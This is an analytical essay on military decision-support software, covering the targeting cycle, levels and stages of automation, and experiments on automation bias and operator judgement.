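# Human augmentation in military decision systems: assisting operators without replacing their judgement

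## Military decision support and the case for automating only the routine

A military decision-support system is software that gathers, analyses or ranks information, or proposes actions, for a person who makes the decision. Such systems date from the 1970s, and the early ones ran on decision trees that programmers wrote by hand. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) recounts how developers have since turned to models that learn from data and can pick vehicles out of a video feed, summarise intercepted radio traffic or draft a briefing.

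Military decision support has uses beyond targeting, which gets most of the public attention. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has examined its use in resupplying artillery units with ammunition and in planning each day's air sorties, which now takes 72 hours. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to an October 2026 congressional audit described in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

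People who build and buy these systems tend to defend them on the principle that machines should take over routine, predictable work, leave high-level decisions to people, and help them decide better. Work is routine if someone can specify its inputs, rules and correct outcome in advance. High-level judgement means setting aims, weighing values and deciding under uncertainty that no rule settles beforehand. Where this division holds, the software augments people by increasing what they can perceive, work out or control, while they still make the decisions.

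### From a sensor report to a decision to strike

Suppose a formation of enemy vehicles is camouflaged near a village. This case is from Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems*, with some additions.

US targeting is a six-phase cycle. In a student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the cycle begins with the commander's objectives, which define the operation's purpose and the intended situation at its end. The later phases are target development, matching weapons to targets, the commander's decision, the mission itself and an assessment of the result.

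After a satellite passes over, a computer-vision model scans the image and marks shapes that resemble military vehicles. In the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, the marks go onto a map layer that the whole staff sees in real time, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. The staff includes the imagery analysts and the field artillery intelligence officer, who links the intelligence staff to the artillery.

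An analyst has to judge whether the software has identified a target correctly. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which a program proposed a target in a satellite image, soldiers confirmed it (a decommissioned tank), and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Identifying a real target takes much more than a matching shape, so the operator, who works with the system directly, has the software search intercepted communications and social-media posts for anything about the same location. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's case, the software returns a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage (the harm a strike would do to civilians and their property).

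The staff now nominate the vehicles, vet the evidence, validate the target and place it on a prioritised list. Anything that forces may attack only under restrictions, or not at all, goes on a separate list, as the Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* explains. Intelligence agencies take part in the vetting and work from a target folder. The folder might contain evidence that a building is a weapons cache and not a general store, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*. The manual also has commanders assess how the enemy is likely to react to the loss. Software can assemble much of the evidence about the building, but predicting the enemy's reaction means guessing what other people will do.

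A targeting analyst asks for options to strike a group of vehicles, and the software pairs the aircraft and launchers within reach with suitable munitions. When new intelligence shows that the vehicles are getting ready to leave, the analyst asks only for what is already on station. The one munition available has a larger blast radius, so the software revises its damage estimate.

The legal adviser, an officer of the Judge Advocate General's corps, must review this version of the plan. The law of armed conflict allows attacks only on military objectives, and it forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The adviser tells the commander whether the strike can meet both requirements. The commander, who has authority over the decision, weighs the risk that the vehicles escape against the added risk to the village and decides whether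 to approve the strike. If it is approved, a firing unit carries it out and analysts examine images of the damage.

Software is involved in nearly every step of targeting. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Maven Smart System, a US decision-support platform, highlights images for analysts, then sends each request to the people who choose targets, to the firing units and back to the analysts who assess damage. Without it, staff do all of this by hand, with many chances for error. Only the commander's approval or refusal involves no software, and the commander gives it just after reading a list, a set of options and a damage estimate that software produced.

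### The kinds of system in service

The systems in use in 2026 fall into roughly five kinds, though a large platform may contain several.

Data fusion joins reports from many sensors into one picture. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists Ukraine's Delta, for example, among the systems Ukrainian forces use to combine and search battlefield sensor data. Object detection is narrower. The XVIII Airborne Corps's BAS-T algorithms search optical and radar images for missile launchers, towed artillery, radars and ships, and mark what they find.

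Target nomination goes further and recommends what to strike. Israel's Gospel system uses drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to propose buildings, tunnels and other infrastructure as targets. Israel says that a person must approve every attack. Plan drafting produces courses of action, the candidate plans that a staff presents to a commander. Maven hosts tools that create, model, test and rank these plans, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, an analysis by the London defence institute RUSI.

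Vehicle control has the longest record of automation, and one of the clearest examples, the catapult launch of an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, involves no targeting. The flight computer sets the aircraft's attitude during the launch, and the pilot keeps both hands off the stick because manual correction makes a crash more likely. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) quotes the flight manual's instruction that the pilot stay "out of the loop" while monitoring the launch closely.

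Wood and colleagues warn that a criticism of one kind of system often does not apply to another. A fusion system and a nomination system can make the same mistake, but they differ in how much depends on their output.

### Advice, weapons and the place of the human

A decision-support system gives its output to a person, whereas an autonomous weapon, as defined in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that Israel's Harpy drone, which finds and destroys enemy radars, arguably met the definition of an autonomous weapon in the early 1990s. The drones that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June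 2025 are closer to the boundary between the two categories. Their operators selected the final target groups on screen, but each drone could adjust its path and continue after losing the radio signal.

Directive 3000.09 does not cover decision-support systems, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider a serious gap. They argue that this software frames the choice before a person considers it, yet policy has presumed that human judgement remains intact as long as the software does not execute the strike. Wood and colleagues reach a related conclusion. Autonomous weapons with narrow tasks mostly raise questions of reliability, such as whether they will hit the right target. With a system that recommends targets, there is also a risk that the person may hand over the morally weighty part of the choice while still formally making it. If that is right, decision-support systems pose a harder problem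 for preserving human judgement than narrow autonomous weapons do, even though they look milder.

Systems also differ in the human's role. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves, whereas with a human "on the loop", it acts by itself while a person monitors it and can veto. An operator who looks away for a minute therefore delays a strike in the first arrangement but lets it go ahead in the second.

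The same hardware can run with an operator in the loop or on the loop. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts that person in the loop. The operator's role depends as much on rules, which can change, as on engineering. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision of the US targeting manual. (The last public edition is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018).) According to the revision, humans currently initiate actions, but in future systems AI would initiate them under human monitoring. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is compatible with the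 revision because the official was describing current practice.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not require a human in the loop. The US government has said it left the phrase vague on purpose because the right level varies with the situation. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. A week later the US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would offset the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed human judgement.

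### From Fitts's list to the present principle

The idea of dividing work between people and machines by aptitude is much older than these systems. A 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts for the US National Research Council, listed the strengths of each. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling the relevant fact from a large store at the right time, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, doing repetitive tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, computing and deducing, and doing many things at once.

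Engineers concluded from Fitts's list that each job should go to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. Later researchers replaced this either-or choice with degrees of automation, most famously in a ten-level scale. Fitts explicitly limited his comparison to "present-day machines", and parts of the list are now out of date. He listed perceiving patterns as a human strength, but object-detection software is now built to do exactly that. Official statements, at least, still assign judgement to people.

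Weapons show the same gradual transfer. Kahn traces it from the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which calculated the point at which a bombardier should release the bombs, to the laser-guided bombs of the Vietnam War, which needed an operator to point a laser at the target, and then to the satellite-guided kits of the late 1990s, which only needed someone to enter coordinates. At each of these steps the machine took over more of the aiming, while a person still chose the specific target. With the target recognition now in development, the operator chooses a category of targets and an area to search, and the machine selects the specific target.

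Kahn also gives the current form of the principle, writing that "in a perfect world" AI lets users spend more time on higher-level strategic choices, such as compliance with the laws of war, while the system handles technical and tactical detail. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, made a similar claim without that qualification in a March 2026 statement quoted by CSET. He said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, while AI cuts work that took hours or days to seconds.

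### The argument in six premises

According to the principle, a decision-support system that takes over routine work will improve decisions and leave them with the people who answer for them. The argument for this conclusion requires six premises.

1. Designers can separate routine work from judgement.
2. Machines do the routine work well enough.
3. Relief from routine work leaves people more attention for judgement.
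4. Operators weigh the machine's output on its merits.
5. Operators and commanders keep the awareness and skill to judge.
6. They have the time and authority to decide otherwise.

The promise of better decisions depends on the first three premises, and the promise that humans will still make those decisions depends on the last three. Whether each of the six holds can vary with what the military software is used for, so a premise may be true for launching a jet but false for ranking buildings.

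Premise 1 comes first because without it a commander could not safely hand anything over. In the example of the vehicles near the village, if ranking them above a radar station already depends on a view of what the operation is for, then the software that ranks them is doing part of the commander's job. Greater accuracy would not fix this, because the problem is that the software made the choice instead of the commander.

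The standard in Premise 2 depends on who would otherwise do the work and on the consequences of an error. If a detector marks tractors as launchers, the mistake reaches everyone further up the chain, because they all work from the same picture. Analysts can guard against this by rechecking every mark, but then the software saves them very little work.

If the software is accurate and sticks to routine matters, the gain so far is only faster or cheaper staff work. The argument needs Premise 3 to conclude that decisions also improve, and that premise could fail. A headquarters might use the hours it saves to process more targets, cut its staff, or find that supervising the software takes up the attention it was meant to free.

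Premise 4 matters because even a good system is sometimes wrong, and the operator is there for those occasions. The argument requires calibrated reliance, which means following advice as often as its reliability in the situation at hand justifies. Operators can rely on a system too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, when the available evidence shows that the machine is wrong. Kahn and colleagues separate acting on bad advice from failing to act because no alert came. In the village, the second error would mean that the software flags no clinic beside the vehicles and so nobody mentions the one visible in the image. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when its reliability warrants following it, which loses whatever premise 2 had gained.

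An operator who is willing to question the software may still lack the knowledge to do so. To notice that a damage estimate is too low, an analyst has to know something about the village and about how such estimates go wrong. Premise 5 therefore requires situation awareness, which is perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. It also requires skill. This requirement is in tension with premise 2, because analysts traditionally learned to judge images and sources by doing the routine work that the principle gives to machines. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list the resulting loss of skill as one way decision support could fail.

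Premise 6 concerns the setting more than the person. A targeting officer who doubts the estimate needs a few minutes to check it while the vehicles prepare to move, and the authority to delay a strike that superiors expect to go ahead. An officer with a few seconds and no real power to refuse still meets the formal definition of a human in the loop, because the machine waited for approval.

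## Stages and levels of automation

Fitts's list assigned each job either to a person or to a machine, but people and machines can share much of the work in a headquarters. Software might show an analyst every vehicle-like shape in an image, only the three shapes most likely to be launchers, or a single launcher, which it adds to the map unless the analyst objects. A designer choosing among these options needs a way to describe how much of the job the machine does.

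### The ten-level scale

The best-known scale came out of research on submersibles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms. Sound is slow and carries little data, so an operator with only an acoustic link can't steer every movement of an arm and has to leave some of the work to a computer on board. The scale describes how much of the work is left to the computer. The wording that later became standard is roughly as follows.

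1. The computer gives no help. The person makes every decision and carries it out.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
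9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it.
10. It decides and acts without any regard to the person.

A human can be in the loop only up to level 5, and is "on the loop" at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the human finds out about an action after it has happened, if at all. Most decision-support systems operate between levels 2 and 5.

Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the scale's published levels "more seriously than were expected". One problem is that the scale gives a single number to a whole job, even when parts of the job are automated to different degrees. For example, an air-defence system might find and identify aircraft by itself but fire only when an operator presses a key. Finding and identifying aircraft is then almost fully automated and firing is almost entirely manual, so an average would describe neither. The levels also cover only choosing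 and acting, and leave out how the machine formed the assessment of the situation on which the choice depends.

### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages, modelled on the steps by which a person takes in information and acts on it. In information acquisition, the machine senses and filters data. In information analysis, it combines the data into an assessment or a prediction. In decision selection, it chooses among possible actions, and in action implementation, it carries out the chosen action. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a designer can automate one stage heavily and the next very little.

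The model also includes criteria for choosing the levels. The primary ones concern the operator:

- mental workload
- situation awareness
- complacency, which means no longer checking a machine because it has worked so far
- loss of skill

A designer picks a provisional level of automation for a stage, estimates its effect on the operator in these four respects, and adjusts it. The designer then applies secondary criteria, mainly the reliability of the automation, the consequences of a wrong decision or action, and how easily the system integrates with others. If these criteria rule the level out, the designer repeats the process.

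The primary criteria tend to conflict. Reducing workload usually favors more automation, while the other three usually favor less. The model has no formula for weighing them against each other, so two competent designers could apply it to the same system and choose different levels of automation.

### One radar track at low and high levels

Suppose a radar at an air base detects an unidentified object 120 kilometres away, flying towards the base at 800 kilometres an hour. It will arrive in nine minutes.

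When information acquisition is automated at a low level, the operator points the antenna at the right sector, picks out an object's echoes from those of birds and weather, and marks them one by one until they form a track, the object's path over time. At a high level, the radar forms the track itself, sends the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and removes whatever its filter classes as clutter. The operator starts with a clean display and one highlighted symbol, and has little reason to wonder what the filter removed.

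When analysis is lightly automated, the software only draws a line projecting the track forward. The operator compares the track with airline routes and filed flight plans, notices that the aircraft never answered the query, and considers whether it might be an airliner with a broken transponder. When analysis is highly automated, the software combines speed, height, route and silence into one label, "probable hostile", and puts the track second on a list of threats. The operator reads the label, and may open the data behind it if the interface allows this and there is time.

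The next stage, decision selection, is the choice of a response. At a low level of automation, the software lists everything the rules permit: calling the aircraft on the radio, sending a fighter to look at it, waiting, or firing. The operator picks one or, if the rules reserve the choice for the commander, passes on the list. At a high level, the software recommends a single response, such as firing two missiles from the northern launcher within 40 seconds, and the operator accepts or refuses. At a still higher level, the software acts on its recommendation after a countdown unless the operator stops it.

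Once someone has decided to fire, the operator of a system with little automation assigns the launcher, enters the target and presses the key for each missile. In a highly automated system, one approval starts the whole sequence. The system fires, guides the missiles, checks whether the target is still flying and fires again if it is. The operator watches and can order it to hold fire.

Real systems mix these levels. THAAD, the US Army's system for intercepting ballistic missiles, has fairly high automation in acquisition, analysis and decision selection, but low automation in implementation, so that a person controls the execution. With THAAD's mix of levels, software would do nearly all the work of interpreting the radar track and choosing a response. The operator would receive a label and a recommendation, and would then press the key.

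### The recommendation for command and control

The THAAD example comes from *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007), which applies the four-stage model to directing military forces. Its intended application was Future Combat Systems, a since-cancelled US Army programme of crewed and robotic vehicles. The paper recommends automating information acquisition and analysis to a very high level where necessary, but decision functions only to a moderate level, at which the operator takes part in the steps leading to a decision and makes the final choice. It allows an exception for decision algorithms that are completely or almost completely reliable, but says designers can rarely guarantee such reliability.

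One argument for automating the early stages is that soldiers have too much to do. A soldier supervising a robotic vehicle also has to answer the radio and watch for attackers, perhaps on the move and under fire. Simulation studies of such crews indicated that these duties severely limit a soldier's ability to supervise even one vehicle. Help with finding and sorting information frees attention, and automated aids can also shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it.

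The argument for restraint in automating the later stages is that a person remains responsible for the outcome and needs to be able to override a lethal system when the commander's goals change, when friendly troops turn out to be in the area, or when something happens that no programmer foresaw. A decision algorithm is also most likely to be wrong in these situations, because its developers had to specify in advance what a good decision looks like.

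Another reason is that information automation, as they describe it, leaves operators to work out for themselves how good each option is. It brings data together and may set out possible actions, but doesn't attach a value to each one or hide the raw data. While evaluating the options, operators may notice that something doesn't fit. Decision automation supplies the values, so operators can skip this work and may also stop looking for options that the software left out. In the radar example, a recommendation to fire would make it less likely that anyone thinks of telephoning the civilian air traffic controllers.

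This is a claim about behaviour, and psychologists have tested it.

### Wrong advice in a simulated command task

An early experiment by Crocoll and Coury (1990) used an air-defence task with an imperfect aid. Some participants received information about a target's status and others received a recommendation about its identity. Faulty output harmed performance more when it came as a recommendation.

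Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) ran a fuller version with 18 participants. The screen showed a battlefield map with enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. Participants had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. They worked with four different aids:

- The information aid listed possible pairings of enemy and friendly units with relevant facts, such as the distance between them, and left the choice open.
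- The low decision aid listed all the pairings in order of priority.
- The medium decision aid gave only the top three.
- The high decision aid gave only the best one.

The experimenters also varied the aid's reliability, making it correct 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in the other.

All the aids improved accuracy when they were correct, the decision aids more than the information aid. Among the decision aids, the benefit was smallest with the full ranking, larger with the top three, and largest with the single best choice. Correct decision aids also made participants significantly faster. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report that wrong advice sharply reduced accuracy with all three decision aids but not with the information aid. This difference appeared mainly at 80 percent reliability. At 60 percent, errors in the information aid also hurt performance, according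 to Rovira and her co-authors' summary of their results.

The drop was also larger at 80 percent reliability than at 60 percent. Participants had less reason to keep checking an aid that failed one time in five than one that failed two times in five. Improving the software may therefore not solve the problem, because each improvement short of perfection can make the remaining errors harder to catch. Fielded systems may well fail less often than one time in five, which is outside the range the experiment covered.

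None of this establishes that the information aid is better overall. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the software is right. Let *g* be the accuracy that a recommendation adds, compared with plain information, when it is right, and let *l* be the accuracy it costs when it is wrong. The recommendation produces more correct decisions on average as long as

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*

or, put differently, as long as *l* is less than *p*/(1 − *p*) times *g*. At 60 percent reliability the loss can be up to one and a half times the gain before the recommendation becomes the worse choice. At 80 percent it can be four times the gain, and at 99 percent it can be 99 times. On a simple count of correct decisions, then, a very reliable recommender will often win even if people follow it into every one of its mistakes.

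The argument for limiting decision automation therefore also depends on the claim that a mistake does much more harm than a correct decision does good. That seems right for firing on an airliner, but it is much less obvious for sending a supply lorry by the slower of two roads, where the same comparison would favour letting the software recommend a route.

### Eighteen experiments together

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) brought together 18 experiments, published or prepared since 1990, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They defined a higher degree as a higher level, a later stage, or both. The tasks included flying, air traffic control and running an industrial process.

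Few of the original studies reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, first by degree of automation and then by result, treating two conditions as tied if their results did not differ to a statistically significant degree. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree. It is 1 if every pair of conditions is in the same order in both rankings, −1 if every pair is in the opposite order, and 0 if there is no relation. The figures below are averages across experiments.

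| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau with more automation | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Main task, after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Second task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

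With more automation, operators performed better while it worked and worse after it stopped. This is called the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further. The research found no safe middle level that keeps the benefits of automation without the drop in performance when it stops, contrary to earlier suggestions that medium automation is best.

The evidence is solid for the first row, where 12 of the 16 experiments found better routine performance with more automation, three found no relation, and one found the reverse. The evidence for the other rows is much weaker. Of the 11 experiments on situation awareness, for example, five found a loss, four found no effect, and two found an improvement. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction and so make significance easier to reach. With two-tailed tests, the p-values double,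 and only the result for routine performance stays below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The most important finding for decision support comes from the six experiments that compared systems on either side of the boundary between analysing information and selecting an action. In these, the average tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failure when the machine takes over some or all of the choice of action. They attribute this to the fact that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation, which helps when the machine stops. They advise designers who worry about breakdowns to keep operators involved in selecting and carrying out actions.

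The evidence behind the −0.90 is narrower than the figure's size suggests. In the study-by-study results, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran both, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis. The meta-analysis looked for the boundary after the overall results were known, and describes this analysis as post hoc. Most participants across all 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts.

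The evidence also doesn't fully match military use, because "breakdown" here means that the automation stopped completely and the operator had to do the task by hand. A targeting system that keeps running but ranks a bus above a rocket launcher is more dangerous than one that stops, because its failure is less obvious. Rovira and her colleagues tested something closer to this case. Both kinds of evidence indicate that risk rises at selection, and this agreement is a better reason to take the boundary seriously than the −0.90 alone. It makes the boundary a sensible default for designers, but not an established law.

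### Does dividing the work misdescribe it?

In a 2002 article on coordination between people and machines, Sidney Dekker and David Woods object to dividing up work in this way at all. They argue that lists and levels treat automation as a substitution, as if a machine could take over one part of a job and leave the rest as it was. In practice the machine changes the job by creating new tasks, such as setting it up, monitoring it and working out why it did something, and new weaknesses in the people who use it. They want designers to ask how people and machines can work together, which depends on whether operators can see what the machine is doing and redirect it.

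Automation can create new tasks for the operator. A flight-management computer saves airline pilots work during the quiet hours of a flight, but if air traffic control changes the runway a few minutes before landing, they have to reprogram it at the busiest moment. A count of the tasks the computer took over would miss this one, because it didn't exist before the computer. Similarly, the radar operator has to decide how aggressively the filter should remove clutter, and has to remember that setting when a small, slow drone fails to appear.

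Parasuraman and colleagues began from the same observation. Their 2000 paper opens by stating that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it, and their primary criteria all concern the effects on the operator. This is a good answer to the charge that they overlooked these changes, but it is less useful for predicting them, since a designer who works through the stages one at a time could easily miss a task that arises between them. The four stages can still be used to describe a system, but the substitution objection means that a designer has to watch operators work with a prototype before settling the levels.

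In its 2012 report on autonomy in military systems, the US Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the department's studies of levels of autonomy. It concluded that they gave designers little help because they focus on the machine rather than on how it and its operators work together. A system also performs many functions at once, each with its own level, and the division of work may change between phases of a mission or between a crew and its headquarters. The board recommended replacing the levels with an explicit statement of which functions and responsibilities belong to people and which to the computer in each phase.

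This is a serious objection to describing automation with a single number from 1 to 10. It is a weaker objection to the four-stage model, which already assigns a level to each function, and designers could also set separate levels for each phase. Adaptive automation varies the level during the work itself. The board's own alternative still requires someone to decide how much the machine should do alone in each function, and the experiments on stages provide some of the little evidence available for that decision.

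A later dispute concerns the experiments. David Kaber, who co-authored four of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis, came to doubt that models built on stages of human information processing are of much use in design. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study the control rooms of industrial plants, largely agree with him. They want research to move from constrained, artificial tasks to real operating environments, where, they accept, the existing models may not describe what operators do. Wickens (2017) replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying the trade-off model in some respects and elaborating it in others can meet some of these concerns. He co-authored both the four-stage model and the meta-analysis, so he is defending his own work, though his claim is modest. The experiment in which 18 people paired units on a screen had none of the staff, chain of command or hours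 of prior discussion found in a headquarters.

### When analysis already half-selects

The recommendation to automate analysis heavily and selection less depends on telling the two apart, which is difficult with a ranked list of targets. A designer could reasonably call the ranking analysis, since it only estimates how threatening each target is and the staff then choose. But if the list has 200 entries and the staff have time to examine 20, the software has in effect excluded the other 180. That is level 3 on the ten-level scale, where the computer narrows the options to a few.

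In the experiment by Rovira and her colleagues, the low decision aid ranked every possible pairing by priority and left the choice to the participant. When the ranking was wrong, accuracy fell sharply, just as it did with the aids that offered three options or one. A designer who followed the advice to automate analysis highly, and who counted ranking as analysis, would therefore be building the kind of aid that the same body of research warns against.

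Defenders of the recommendation can reply that they never counted ranking by merit as analysis. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo classify a system as information automation because it typically attaches no value to the options, and a priority is a value. By that definition, a prioritised threat list belongs to decision selection, even if it was bought as analysis. The reply is consistent, but it places the boundary earlier than many builders of these systems would, and much of what they sell as help with information would then be restricted.

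Some ways of ordering information depend less on judgement than others. Sorting radar tracks by time of arrival uses a quantity that anyone can check, and the operator can re-sort them by height or speed. A "threat" ranking depends on how someone chose to weigh speed against a missing transponder signal, a decision the operator usually can't see. But even arrival time puts a fast airliner above a slow drone, so an operator who works down the list from the top has accepted a view about which matters more.

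## Can routine work be separated from high-level judgement?

A commander can hand over a good deal of work without giving up any meaningful judgement, even if sorting radar tracks by arrival time commits an operator to a view of what matters. All software reflects somebody's priorities, so the sorting example is not enough to show that headquarters work is never purely routine, or that premise 1 fails. How much work can be handed over depends on what judgement is, and psychologists, engineers and economists describe it differently.

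### What counts as judgement

In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), the engineer Jens Rasmussen sorted the behaviour of people who run complex equipment by the kind of thinking it takes. Skill-based behaviour is practised action that needs almost no attention, such as holding an aircraft level. Rule-based behaviour means recognising a familiar situation and applying the procedure for it, as a crew does when an engine-fire light comes on. When no procedure fits, people use knowledge-based behaviour and work out what to do from their aims and their understanding of how the equipment works.

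On this account, judgement begins roughly where the rules no longer cover the situation. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) extended Rasmussen's scheme to include expertise and the uncertainty of the surroundings. She considers skill-based work the best candidate for automation if the sensors are good enough. For example, an autopilot holds altitude better than most pilots do, but not when ice blocks the tubes that measure airspeed. For rule-based and knowledge-based work, she prefers that people and computers share the task, with the computer searching through large numbers of options and the person free to think of something else. Tasks that need expertise in very uncertain conditions are the hardest to automate, according to a summary of one of her talks in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man Machine?* (2018).

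In a 1986 study, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues asked 26 fire commanders, who had 23 years' experience on average, about 156 decisions they had made at difficult fires. They found signs that the commander had compared options side by side in fewer than 12 percent of these decisions. Usually the commander recognised the fire as a certain type, thought of an action that suited it, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead unless they foresaw a problem. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision.

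In one of Klein's cases, a lieutenant led his crew into a house to put out what looked like a small kitchen fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the living room was strangely hot and quiet. He ordered everyone out without quite knowing why. Soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement.

This is a problem for premise 1, because the lieutenant based his judgement on small details he noticed while doing routine work. If a machine had handled the hose and reported "kitchen fire, 92 percent", a commander standing outside would still have had the authority to decide, but would have known much less.

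Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, draw the line elsewhere, dividing a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether a shape in an image is a launcher. Judgement determines the best way to act given one's goals and values. Machine learning has made prediction much easier, which makes judgement more valuable because people need it to use the predictions. If detection software finds 500 vehicles where analysts used to find 20, somebody has to decide whether the other 480 matter.

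They then sort tasks by the quality of the data and the clarity of the judgement. If the data are good and everyone agrees on what counts as success, as might be true of ordering spare parts, a machine can do the job alone. If the data are good but the aims are hard to state, people and machines should work together. If the data are poor as well, people should decide. A clear aim with poor data is the combination to watch for, because the clear aim makes the task look ready for a machine when it isn't. They call this premature automation.

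It is easy to read too much into their argument. A greater need for judgement doesn't guarantee that more of it will be available, and a headquarters could easily end up with 480 extra decisions and nobody to make them.

### An aircraft, a damage estimate and a database

Identifying an aircraft looks routine because there is a right answer. Kahn and colleagues had West Point cadets and members of the public each classify aircraft in ten scenarios, five fairly easy and then five harder. Participants gave a first answer, saw a recommendation that the experimenters attributed to an AI or to a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters knew the right answers, so they could make the advice correct in some scenarios and wrong in others.

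An air-defence crew has to act before anyone knows the right answer. Suppose software estimates that a track is hostile with probability *p*. Let *A* be the harm of firing on a harmless aircraft and *B* the harm of letting a hostile one through. Firing then has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and holding fire has an expected harm of *p* × *B*. Firing does less expected harm only if

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

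If shooting down an airliner is as bad as letting an attacker through, the threshold for firing is a 50 percent probability that the aircraft is hostile. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 99 percent. Estimating the probability is prediction, which a crew can leave to software if the software is good at it, but deciding how much worse one mistake is than the other is judgement. The label "probable hostile" mixes prediction with judgement, because someone had to choose the probability at which it appears.

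A commander can choose that probability in advance, and applying the label then becomes routine. But the choice can go out of date, and the software's accuracy can change. For example, a classifier might recognise 95 percent of hostile aircraft and wrongly label 5 percent of harmless ones as hostile. If half of all unidentified aircraft are hostile, its "hostile" label is right 95 percent of the time. If only one in a hundred is hostile, the label is right about 16 percent of the time. The same software could therefore satisfy premise 2 during an air raid but no longer satisfy it once airliners resume flying.

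Estimating civilian harm takes more steps. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2012) sets out the US method, which has five levels of analysis. Analysts first validate the target and check what stands near it, then consider which weapon to use and how to use it. If these levels haven't ruled out harm, they estimate casualties by combining the area affected with tables of how many people normally occupy that kind of building by day or by night.

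Software can do this geometry and multiplication faster and more accurately than people. But a table of normal occupancy won't show that forty people from the next village are sheltering in a school. Someone also has to decide who counts as a civilian. If analysts record a man of unknown status as a fighter, the civilian casualty estimate falls by one before the commander sees it.

No table can determine whether seven expected deaths are excessive in relation to the military advantage, but a commander may treat the number as if it did. If a command requires a senior officer's approval above ten expected deaths, an estimate of seven can look acceptable, although the limit only determines who must decide. Designers can reduce this danger by showing the physical damage, the assumptions about who is present and the legal question separately. The routine work can then be separated from the judgement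 fairly well.

Keeping a target database current is the most routine of these jobs. Someone should check that each entry matches what is on the ground, and recheck it before it gets too old. People do this badly because it is dull and never urgent. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms-supply agency, though China never accepted that the strike was a mistake. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that analysts had used a flawed method to locate the agency, and that none of the databases for checking targets had the embassy's correct address, although it had moved there in 1996.

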